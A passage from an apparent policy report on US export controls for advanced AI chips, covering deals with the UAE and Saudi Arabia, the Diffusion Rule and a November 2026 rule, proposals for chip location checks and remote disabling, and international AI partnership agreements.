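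Washington has gained some ability to monitor the chips that G42 owns. Helberg told Congress in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system (a "common operating picture") to let American officials confirm that nobody was using the company's clusters in breach of export rules. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the system is designed to track every workload and every token, a small unit of text that a model processes.

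Such detailed records might help reveal military use, but the system's stated purpose is to verify who has access. Helberg described the system as voluntary and covering G42's clusters, so chips the armed forces bought themselves would apparently fall outside it. When officials from both countries met in March, the Emiratis said they wanted closer alignment with American technology "while preserving the UAE’s sovereign decision-making", according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026).

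### Whether Huawei could have filled the gap

Sacks argued that Biden's restrictions had driven Gulf countries towards China, while Trump's policy "boxes China out of the Middle East". If Huawei could have replaced Nvidia, Washington had little leverage to lose and was right to sell quickly.

The evidence from 2025 does not support this. Huawei offered potential customers in the UAE a few thousand Ascend 910B chips, which were a generation old, and remote access to better systems in China. As of July 2025, it had made little progress. Its first announced deployment of AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000 chips.

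Huawei's limited production was the main obstacle to supplying the UAE with Chinese chips. Estimates reported by Just Security put the company's 2025 output at about 300,000 of its 910B chips and 100,000 of their successor. Even if China had exported all of them, they would have been fewer and less powerful than the 500,000 chips a year that Washington planned to approve for the UAE alone. Chinese companies also wanted more chips than Huawei could make. Those estimates may have been too low, and output may have grown since, so the comparison is a weaker guide to the UAE's options in late 2026.

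In 2023, G42 threw out working Huawei equipment to get American chips, which also suggests that it lacked a good Chinese alternative.

Huawei is a more serious competitor in ordinary cloud computing, which needs fewer advanced chips. It has a cloud region in Riyadh, and *Silicon Statecraft* argues that some Saudi customers found its service quicker and simpler than American ones that required extra checks, though no large migration to Huawei was documented. Strict American rules therefore put some government contracts at risk, but in 2025 Washington could probably have asked for much more in exchange for AI chips without losing the sale to Huawei.

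### Saudi Arabia still has to ask

The July rule did not give Saudi Arabia the same status. On the day of the November 2025 authorisation, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. The authorisation covered less than 6 per cent of that number, and Humain had received at least some of the authorised chips by the end of the year. Humain also planned data centres with Elon Musk's company xAI, including one of 500 megawatts.

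On paper, this gives Washington more leverage over Saudi Arabia than over the UAE, because it can set terms for each new batch of chips. However, no public condition covers the Saudi military's use of AI. Lawfare proposed asking both governments to replace Chinese cloud services and limit their investments in Chinese AI. In 2024, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco took part in a $400 million investment round for the Chinese AI developer Zhipu.

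Washington's position could weaken for two reasons. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel to ask for the terms that the UAE received, and Washington will find it harder to refuse them after agreeing to those terms with the UAE. Humain may also want the chips less than its announcements suggest. Its executives gave few specifics about their plans in a May 2026 interview, and Saudi officials had begun to emphasise using existing models over training new ones.

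### Sudan

Sudan is the clearest test of whether chips brought wider influence. The army there has been fighting a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), since April 2023, in a war that has killed more than 150,000 people, according to Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee. Members of Congress and other investigators have accused the UAE of arming the RSF, which the Emirati government denies.

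The Biden administration tried to get a commitment from the UAE not to arm the RSF, and in December 2024 it told Congress that the UAE had said it was not sending the group weapons and would not do so. The following month two Democrats, Senator Chris Van Hollen and Representative Sara Jacobs, said that the UAE was still supplying them. On 13 May 2025 the State Department approved $1.4 billion in arms sales to the UAE over objections from members of Congress who raised the same concern. Washington and Abu Dhabi announced their AI partnership two days later.

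None of the Commerce Department's published terms for the chips, from the 2025 framework to the July 2026 rule, mentions Sudan. In September 2025 the UAE joined the United States, Saudi Arabia and Egypt in calling for a truce there, but no public evidence connects that call to chip licences. American officials may have pressed the UAE harder in private. On the available evidence, access to chips did not change Emirati policy in Sudan, and Washington never openly tried to use it for that purpose.

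The demand might have been practical. Investigators can follow cargo flights and identify captured weapons much more easily than they can find out how an army uses its software. The UAE wanted chips badly in 2025 and had no good substitute. But Washington would have had to risk delaying the investments, and soon afterwards it would have been quarrelling with a partner whose help it wanted against Iran.

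### What the Gulf can withhold

Unlike Israel and Ukraine, which receive American money, the UAE is a source of capital. MGX, which is backed by G42 and the Emirati sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, was exploring plans in 2025 to raise up to $50 billion from outside investors. Emirati investors have also put money into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to UAE Preferred, a site that promotes Emirati investment. American AI companies that want to sell to the UAE or raise capital there therefore have reason to oppose a cut-off.

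The UAE cannot easily pull out of a data centre it has financed in Texas, and Washington could freeze Emirati assets in an extreme dispute. But the UAE can delay the next project without openly breaking a promise, because it has not divided its $1.4 trillion pledge into specific investments. Just Security noted that Gulf governments could also freeze payments or turn back to Chinese companies if they felt that Washington had not kept its commitments.

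The American military also relies on both countries. The US Air Force has long operated from Al Dhafra air base near Abu Dhabi and Prince Sultan air base in Saudi Arabia, and American warships regularly call at the port of Jebel Ali in Dubai. This support became more valuable during the war with Iran. The Wall Street Journal reported that Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the fighting began. The UAE got its new export status within five months. The timing fits reverse leverage, although Abu Dhabi had been lobbying for the change for years.

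The dependence is mutual, since the UAE relies on American weapons and protection against Iranian attack. In Dalton's terms, both sides are vulnerable, as the United States and El Salvador were in the 1980s. Unlike in the UAE's case, Washington repeatedly made demands about how the Salvadoran army behaved.

The war could reduce the value of the Gulf's offer. Iran hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE early in the fighting and later threatened the Abu Dhabi campus. Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. It calculated that, even with fairly mild assumptions about delays, shipping and insurance, a data centre in the UAE would now earn less than one in the United States.

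The same attacks give American companies with servers in the Gulf a reason to want it defended. Some observers suspected from the start that Gulf governments were investing in American AI partly to secure American protection. If so, American ownership of most of the chips also suits the UAE, because a president who abandoned Abu Dhabi would also be abandoning the property of Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI.

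## Worldwide chip licensing and proposals to track or disable exported chips

Washington negotiated licences with the UAE one at a time, but it has also tried twice to write worldwide rules. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 and never enforced it. A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Both are mainly meant to keep China from using advanced chips, so a friendly government could fully comply with either and still let software choose its army's targets. Some researchers and members of Congress want to go further and build controls into the chips, which might let Washington locate or disable a chip years after delivery.

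### Three groups of countries

The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to any country. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that a buyer's country would have affected how easily it could get a licence or avoid needing one.

The most favoured group was the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy chips without individual licences. They had to certify that they would get BIS's permission before passing the chips to companies from outside the group or renting them to those companies to train the most advanced models.

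The least favoured group was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, whose applications BIS would presume to deny.

Every other country fell into a middle group, which included treaty allies such as Poland, the Philippines and Thailand, as well as Israel, India, Singapore and the UAE. Each could import chips up to a fixed total for 2025 to 2027. BIS would review applications with a presumption of approval until the country reached its cap, and with a presumption of denial after that. A government that gave the United States suitable national security assurances could have its cap raised by up to 100 per cent.

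That offer was a clear case of conditionality because it tied a measurable reward to a stated act. It resembled the instalments that worked in the Philippines in 1950, but BIS dropped the rule before anyone could see whether governments would accept.

Large data-centre operators could obtain more chips by accepting stricter terms. An operator from the favoured group could get a single authorisation to build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries. It could place no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside the group, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American operators also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A country in the middle group could therefore have hosted many American-run chips while owning few itself.

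### What the limits come to in chips

Both rules measure computing power by total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can carry out each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can carry out about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

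| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule: computing power a data centre can provide to companies from embargoed countries without triggering the new licence requirement | 12 million | 760 |
| Diffusion Rule: chips one buyer could receive in a year under an exemption for small orders | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Diffusion Rule: starting limit for an authorised operator from the middle group, in one country | 633 million | 40,000 |
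| Diffusion Rule: basic cap for a middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |

The caps were tight compared with what followed. Four months after BIS published the rule, the Trump administration was planning to let the UAE import up to 500,000 chips a year.

A threshold of 760 H100s is low enough to hinder the training of very large models. The Diffusion Rule treated a model as advanced if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to do that. They could still run a finished model for many users. About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s would reach the same threshold.

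### Security terms and model weights

BIS presented the Diffusion Rule as a way to reward responsible buyers. Countries and companies willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations" would get access to the most advanced American models and the chips to train them, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, a summary for exporters.

Most of the terms were about security. Authorised operators had to meet strict American standards for protecting government data in the cloud, vet their staff, protect chips in transit and report twice a year how many chips each facility held. They also had to show that nobody in China or another embargoed country owned, controlled or influenced them.

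The rule would also have required developers to get a licence to export the weights of any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. BIS would have refused by default if the recipient was headquartered outside the favoured group. Companies within the group could have received weights without a licence if they kept them in a secure facility. The rule exempted weights published for anyone to download, and unpublished weights less powerful than the best published ones.

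Storing weights securely is good safety practice, and no later general American chip rule has required it. But none of the main obligations Hogan Lovells lists required a developer to test whether its model was dangerous or to limit what the model could do once running.

### Dropped after four months

Companies would have had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS promised a replacement without saying what it would contain. Parts of the rule had written older BIS guidance into the regulations, so for the next year and a half exporters were unsure which parts still applied.

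BIS formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026. It kept the provision extending American control to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, whatever their destination, but deleted the category for model weights. The US government can still act against a particular developer by letter, as it did against Anthropic in June 2026.

The protests suggest one reason it is hard to set terms for the whole world at once. A country that objects to its own licence has to bargain alone, but the Diffusion Rule gave many governments, including several treaty allies, the same complaint at the same time. American chip companies, which stood to lose sales, also complained.

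### The rule of November 2026

The new rule sets no country caps for most of the world and focuses on two ways Chinese companies might get computing power. BIS calls AI "super intelligence" throughout, following an executive order that renamed it.

A Chinese company that could not legally buy advanced American chips could still rent access to them over the internet from a data centre in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that American export controls did not prevent this before November, because BIS had long held that providing computing power was not an export. The rule narrows that position by requiring a supplier to get a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in an embargoed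 country or Macau.

BIS will review these applications case by case and may approve some. It has exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American parts does not apply here, so a server maker cannot avoid the rule by putting a controlled chip into a much more expensive foreign machine.

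The other route was to ship chips to a third country and smuggle them on from there. The rule therefore requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and lets the commerce secretary add other countries after consulting colleagues. Buyers with an American parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

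BIS chose the five countries because they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the bureau gave no country-by-country evidence of this risk. The five include Thailand, an ally that has a defence treaty with the United States.

BIS may not be fully committed to the rule it has to enforce. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule written by anyone else. The El Salvador case showed how a client can benefit when parts of the American government disagree about pressuring it, though nobody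 has reported a similar disagreement over chips.

The rule had clearer support in Congress. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

### How Singapore and Malaysia responded

Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure carefully. They were consulting companies and American officials, and looking for ways to give Singaporean businesses "trusted access" to the technology, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

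Malaysia had a lot to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that operators should comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government also asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify the country's 117 approved data-centre projects once it had the official requirements.

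By 1 December Malaysia had told those projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with seven companies on an American blacklist. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that day that Malaysia could accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies be exported only to the United States (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). But he said it would not agree to anything that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets. BIS's summary of the November rule contains neither restriction, so Anwar was apparently referring to wider trade negotiations.

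Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026) reported that on 6 December he called the chip restrictions "quite worrying" but said the situation was under control for now. Two ministers were to assess the effects.

Malaysia quickly accepted a narrow demand and rejected a broad one in advance. Avoiding seven companies requires little sacrifice, and Malaysia can show that it has done so. Barring Chinese investors would require far more. As in El Salvador, a client's quick agreement to a specific request is poor evidence that it would accept a more demanding one.

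### What the two rules leave out

| Aim | Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing diversion | Country caps, chip counts, ownership checks, limits on renting to outsiders | Licences for five countries, checks on customers' owners, licences for data centres serving companies from embargoed countries |
| Limiting the approved buyer's military use | Operators had to check their own ties to military users | Nothing in BIS's summary |
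| Improving safety practice | Cybersecurity, staff vetting, secure storage of weights | Nothing in BIS's summary |

In the November rule, BIS warns that advanced AI could help its users develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, and carry out coordinated cyber-espionage. But BIS tries to prevent this by keeping computing power from companies in hostile countries. If a Singaporean company bought chips with a licence and trained a model for Singapore's air force, it would present none of the risks the rule describes.

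The Diffusion Rule came a little closer to limiting military use by requiring authorised operators to examine their ties to armies and military intelligence services, including joint research. American export rules restrict sales to military users mainly in China, Russia and a few other countries, so this check would probably have had little effect on an operator working for a friendly army. It also set no limit on what an army could do with the chips.

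Its restriction on training advanced models was even closer to a use condition, because it covered a particular kind of work. But whether it applied depended on the customer, so a German company could train a very large model for the German army without violating it.

BIS could add use conditions to individual licences under either rule, and the November rule gives it more opportunities to do so in five countries. It can ask what the chips are for whenever a Thai or Brazilian company applies. In the Gulf, BIS used licence applications to set security and reporting terms and to push for investment.

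### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, bought Nvidia chips in deals reportedly worth $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Some of the chips may have gone to China. In November 2026 Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on suspicion of diverting chips. The November rule does not cite the company as a reason for the new controls.

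In October 2025, The New York Times reported that American officials were investigating Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's large customers. Nvidia said that it had made its own inquiries and found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products. Either the suspicions are wrong or Nvidia could not detect diversion involving a large customer. Nvidia also stood to lose billions of dollars in sales if it found any.

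In late 2026, Malaysian customs officials and regulators had no complete record of which local data centres had bought Nvidia chips. According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), Johari asked parliament how Washington could expect Malaysia to enforce the rules without knowing who the importers were. He wanted Washington to supply a list so that Malaysia could track shipments in a public register.

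Washington may not have had a full list either. Before November, an exporter generally did not need a licence to send these chips to Malaysia, so the government often had no application on file. Nvidia also sells many of its chips through server makers, which find the final buyer. The new licences and monthly reports should provide much of this information for future sales, but they cannot show where earlier chips have gone.

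Diversion here could mean that someone moved chips to China, or that the chips stayed in Malaysia while Chinese customers used them over the internet. An inspector could discover the first by counting the remaining chips, but in the second case every chip would still be in place. The rental might well have been legal until November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of such earlier arrangements "contestable".

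These questions all concern who had the chips. As far as anyone has reported, neither American nor Malaysian investigators have tried to find out what the chips were computing, which a patron would need to know to enforce a limit on military use.

### Proving where a chip is

In a 2024 paper for IAPS, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed a way to detect chip smuggling without sending inspectors, by measuring how long a signal takes to travel to a chip and back. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key that no other chip has and sends back. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

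Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the query, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A radio signal could travel about 50% faster, which gives a more cautious limit of 1,500 kilometres.

If the server is in Singapore, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point. A server in Bangkok would need an answer within about 8 milliseconds to rule out the mainland, or 5 if the signal might travel by radio, because southern China is only a little over 800 kilometres away.

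The test is better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at proving that it has been moved. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make a signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is near the server that contacted it. A slow reply may just mean that the cable takes a long route or the network is busy. Servers in several cities would narrow down the location, but an owner could still decline to connect the chip. Armed forces often keep sensitive computers off the internet for good reasons, so a rule would have to cover chips that do not reply.

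Location checks also depend on the chip's key staying secret. If someone could copy the key or make another machine answer for the chip, the measurement would show only where that other machine was. The checks would therefore work best alongside sales records and occasional inspections. American officials already use simpler methods. Reuters reported in August 2025 that they had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers they thought might be diverted to China.

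### Licences that lapse

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the think tank CNAS, proposes chips that need a regularly renewed licence to work at full power. The licence would be a small, digitally signed file that the chip can check. When the licence expired, the chip would slow down or stop until its owner obtained a new one.

The chip would not need a permanent internet connection, since the owner could download the file elsewhere and carry it into the building. The issuer could refuse to renew the licence if the chip had disappeared or its owner had broken the terms of sale.

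A chip would then still depend on its supplier after delivery, much as a power station depends on fresh fuel. The patron could also punish a small breach with a small penalty, such as shutting down one data centre for a month.

But a patron still has to detect the breach. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a client would lose 10 by complying with a demand and 40 if its chips stopped for a few months. The client thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its patron will stop the chips after catching a violation. If the patron demands that the chips stay in an approved building, and location checks would catch 90 per cent of violations, the client's expected loss from defiance is 0.9 × 0.5 × 40, or 18, so it complies. If the patron demands that an officer study every target before a strike, but has only a 10 per cent chance of learning that officers are skipping this step, the expected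 loss is 2, so the client ignores the demand even though its patron could turn off its chips.

### Remote disabling and Nvidia's objections

A more direct method is a command that shuts down a chip remotely. It could work within minutes, whereas a lapsing licence would not take effect until it expired. However, the command would not reach a machine that its owner had disconnected. If the issuer of lapsing licences had a technical fault or went out of business, chips would stop although nobody wanted them to, while chips with remote disabling would keep running until somebody sent the command.

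Nvidia opposes such features. In an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that hidden controls in chips would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit. He compared the idea to the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s designed to let the government read private messages. Researchers found flaws in it and buyers avoided it. Advocates of remote disabling sometimes compare it to the feature that erases a lost phone, but Reber replied that the phone's owner controls that feature.

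The security objection to an off switch is serious because someone who stole the keys might be able to disable many chips at once, including those used by hospitals, power companies and armies. Engineers could reduce this danger by requiring several organisations to approve each command or by limiting how many chips one command could stop. They cannot eliminate it, because attackers could target any working switch. A location check is less dangerous because it only reports information, though an enemy could use that information to find an army's computers.

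Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object. A few days before Reber's post, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. Allies would probably object more politely, but Israel's cloud contract shows that a friendly government will go to great lengths to prevent foreigners from cutting it off. A defence ministry might buy chips with a kill switch for its payroll and slower ones without a switch for its targeting software. The patron could then disable the payroll system but not the targeting software, which would concern it more.

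### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties soon introduced a version in the House. The bill as introduced would bar the export of advanced chips that lack a way to verify their location, starting within six months of the bill becoming law. Licence holders would have to tell BIS promptly if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user, or showed signs of tampering. The Commerce Department would also study whether to require further security features.

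The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks on exported chips, but the changes BIS lists in its November 2026 rule do not include any. The rule relies on exporters and data centres to investigate their customers.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed software that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with the company's servers, and that it would be available first for Blackwell chips. Nvidia described it as a tool to help customers monitor the health of their machines. Customers choose whether to install it, and it cannot shut chips down.

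The manufacturer has built a location check, which undercuts the argument that such checks are technically impractical. A voluntary tool does little to stop smugglers, who can choose not to use it. It could still help honest buyers prove they have kept their promises, and BIS could make it a licence condition for the five countries without waiting for Congress.

### What a chip could show about its use

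A location check would show that a chip was in an approved data centre near Kuala Lumpur, but not whether it was translating documents or choosing targets. Expiring licences and remote disabling don't reveal how a chip is used either, though a patron could use them to punish a client for misuse it discovered by other means.

A supplier could restrict some uses in advance without observing them. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, examined a design that would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a small, fixed set of other chips. This would make it hard to build a cluster for training a very large model, but would do little to limit targeting software, which may need only a few chips.

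Workload records come closer to showing how chips are used. A cloud operator can see how many chips a customer is using, for how long, and how much data passes between them. That may be enough to tell whether the customer is training a model or running one, but it would not reveal whether the model is used to detect tumours or tanks. G42's planned monitoring system in the UAE would keep similar records.

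In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify how a developer had trained a model. Chips would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the weights during training. The developer would later give an inspector its training data and a record of the process, and the inspector would rerun selected parts of the training to see whether they produced the same fingerprints. The method could in principle show that a developer had trained a model on pictures from military drones or left out a promised safety step.

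Checking how a model was trained would require far more cooperation than checking a chip's location, which needs only the chip's reply to a random number. A defence ministry would have to open some of its most secret data to an inspector whom its patron trusted. Even then, the inspector would learn how the ministry had trained the model but not how officers used its recommendations. The ministry could also run the finished model on other chips, perhaps older ones without any of these features, at a site the patron didn't know about.

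## Partnership agreements and what they ask about safety and military use

An export licence covers particular chips for a particular buyer. Since 2025 the United States has also signed broader technology agreements with dozens of friendly governments. It has mostly used them to promote American exports, keep Chinese companies out of supply chains and encourage light regulation, though it could have used them to set common rules on testing powerful models or using AI in war.

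| Arrangement | What partners get | What partners must do | Who checks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program | Packages of chips, models and software, sometimes with American government finance | Nothing new, because the program's conditions apply to the sellers | The Commerce Department vets the sellers | Export law still applies to each sale |
| Pax Silica declaration | A promise to try to give trusted partners access to AI technology | Cooperate on supply chains, investment security and protecting technology | Nobody | Not binding, no penalty |
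| Technology agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea | Joint research and cooperation between safety institutes | Support AI exports and "pro-innovation" policy | In Britain's case, ministers from both sides | Not binding, but either side can stop cooperating |
| AUKUS, advanced technology | Joint trials and licence-free transfers of most military technology | Keep the technology among approved users | Export control authorities | Binding export law, with fines, prison or loss of approval |

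### The AI Exports Program

President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 to sell foreign customers the "full stack", meaning everything they need to run AI, from chips to finished applications. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to propose packages by 30 June 2026. American officials promote the approved packages to foreign buyers, and may give them priority in licence reviews and refer them for government loans. The agency planned to decide within 60 days of accepting a complete proposal, so it was due to finish the first round in about September.

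Most of the conditions concern nationality. American content should normally make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value, and Americans should own and control at least 51 per cent of the company behind the model. Companies from China and other "countries of concern" cannot join a group or work as its subcontractors. In exceptional cases a foreign company can provide the chips or the model, but only for its own country.

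Sellers must also describe how they will protect the package's software and data, and which American cybersecurity standards or equivalents they will meet. Cybersecurity is one part of safety practice, but the call for proposals does not require anyone to test whether the model itself could be dangerous.

The call gives defence as an example of what the applications might be for and sets no limits on military use. Officials consider end uses and end users when they judge a proposal, but a group doesn't have to name a buyer. Officials could therefore approve a package that includes targeting software without knowing which army would use it. They would have to raise any objection later, when a seller applied for an export licence.

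### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and data centres for AI. By the end of June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Israel, the UAE, Japan, Britain and the European Union, according to Britain News' *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama*.

The signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* call trustworthy AI systems essential to their security and agree to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". The declaration contains no commitments on safety testing or military use and sets up no inspections or penalties. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean defends the initiative but notes that critics find it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

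At a summit in June 2026, 35 governments moved further away from safety rules. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, they backed a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and planned to explore exporting AI technology together. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica for the State Department, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

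Signing the Pax Silica declaration did not give any ally priority access to Anthropic's models. The declaration's signatories had promised to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced on 25 June that the EU had joined. An American export order of 12 June still barred foreigners from Anthropic's models that day. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Washington made its first exceptions the next day, all for American organisations.

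### The technology agreements of 2025

Britain signed a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States in September 2025, and Japan and South Korea signed similar agreements in October. The British agreement covers nuclear energy and quantum computing as well as AI, and BritishAmerican Business' *The US UK Technology Prosperity Deal* counts 27 commitments in it. But the agreement does not oblige either government to change its laws or provide specific funding, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025). Verdict reported that ministers from the two countries are supposed to review progress every year.

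All three agreements mention safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain's AI Security Institute are to exchange staff and compare methods of measuring what models can do, according to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025). The agreement does not require developers to submit models to either institute, and neither institute can stop a release. It also commits both governments to "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption*. None of the three agreements limits how the partner's armed forces use AI.

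Washington soon used even a non-binding agreement as leverage. It suspended the British one in December 2025, reportedly because Britain was slow to make concessions in wider trade talks. Talks restarted in February, but Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, described the revival as still partial in late October. The two governments still disagreed over Britain's digital services tax and its online safety rules. Washington was therefore pressing Britain on how it regulates technology, but in order to reduce restrictions on American companies.

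Japan and South Korea both signed the AI opportunity statement in June 2026, so their cooperation with Washington was evidently continuing.

### AUKUS

Australia, Britain and the United States formed the AUKUS defence pact in 2021. It is best known for its nuclear-powered submarines, but its second part covers advanced military technology, including AI. In a drone trial in England in April 2023, the three countries exchanged AI models for detecting military targets and retrained them while the drones were in the air. Since 2024, an exemption in American arms export rules has let approved organisations in the three countries share most military technology without individual licences.

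AUKUS is much stricter than the other arrangements because people who pass this technology to outsiders can be fined or imprisoned. But no published AUKUS rule forbids an Australian commander from using a shared model to choose targets in a way American officials disliked. Those officials may see little need for such a rule, because the three armed forces have similar legal standards and often fight together.

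The Pentagon completed a review of AUKUS in December 2025, and the pact continued. In September 2026 Britain and the United States announced a partnership on military AI and autonomy. Teams from the two defence ministries will work together on "trusted and interoperable capabilities" (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026). Interoperable systems are ones the two forces can use together, which will probably require some common testing, at least to make sure that neither force's drones mistake the other's ships for targets.

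### Military principles with nothing attached

The United States can draw on an agreed set of rules for military AI, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It launched the declaration in 2023, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia. They agreed that lawyers should review AI weapons and that senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses. They also agreed that armed forces should define what each system is for, test it throughout its life, train the people who use it, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways.

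The Declaration is not binding and has no inspectors. Governments do not receive chips, money or models for endorsing it, or lose them for ignoring it. Many of its principles are also too general to check. Testing a system "throughout its life" could mean running a rigorous trial after every software update or filling in a form once a year.

Washington could still have copied some of them into its supply agreements. A client could easily prove, for example, that it had appointed a senior official to approve new AI weapons. But American policy has been moving away from such limits. In February 2026 the United States declined to sign a new statement of principles at a summit on military AI in Spain. Chatham House notes that on 5 June a national security directive told American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A president who rejects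 such conditions from American suppliers would have trouble persuading allies to accept them.

### Who pays for safety testing

Ten governments formed an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024. The members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator.

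The network has no laboratory or large budget of its own. Each government funds its own institute, and the members sometimes run joint exercises. In 2025, for example, Singapore led tests of whether AI agents would leak private information or assist fraud, while Britain led the tests on cybersecurity. Several members ran the tests in their own languages. Developers do most of the testing of new models but let some of the institutes test them too.

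Government safety testing has not followed the burden-sharing model, in which the largest country pays the most and the smaller ones rely on it. Britain's institute had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025, whereas Congress had given its American counterpart about $10 million in 2024. Relative to the size of its economy, Britain was spending more than 50 times as much. The comparison leaves out testing by American intelligence agencies and by the developers, most of which are American, but Britain still seems very unlikely to be free-riding.

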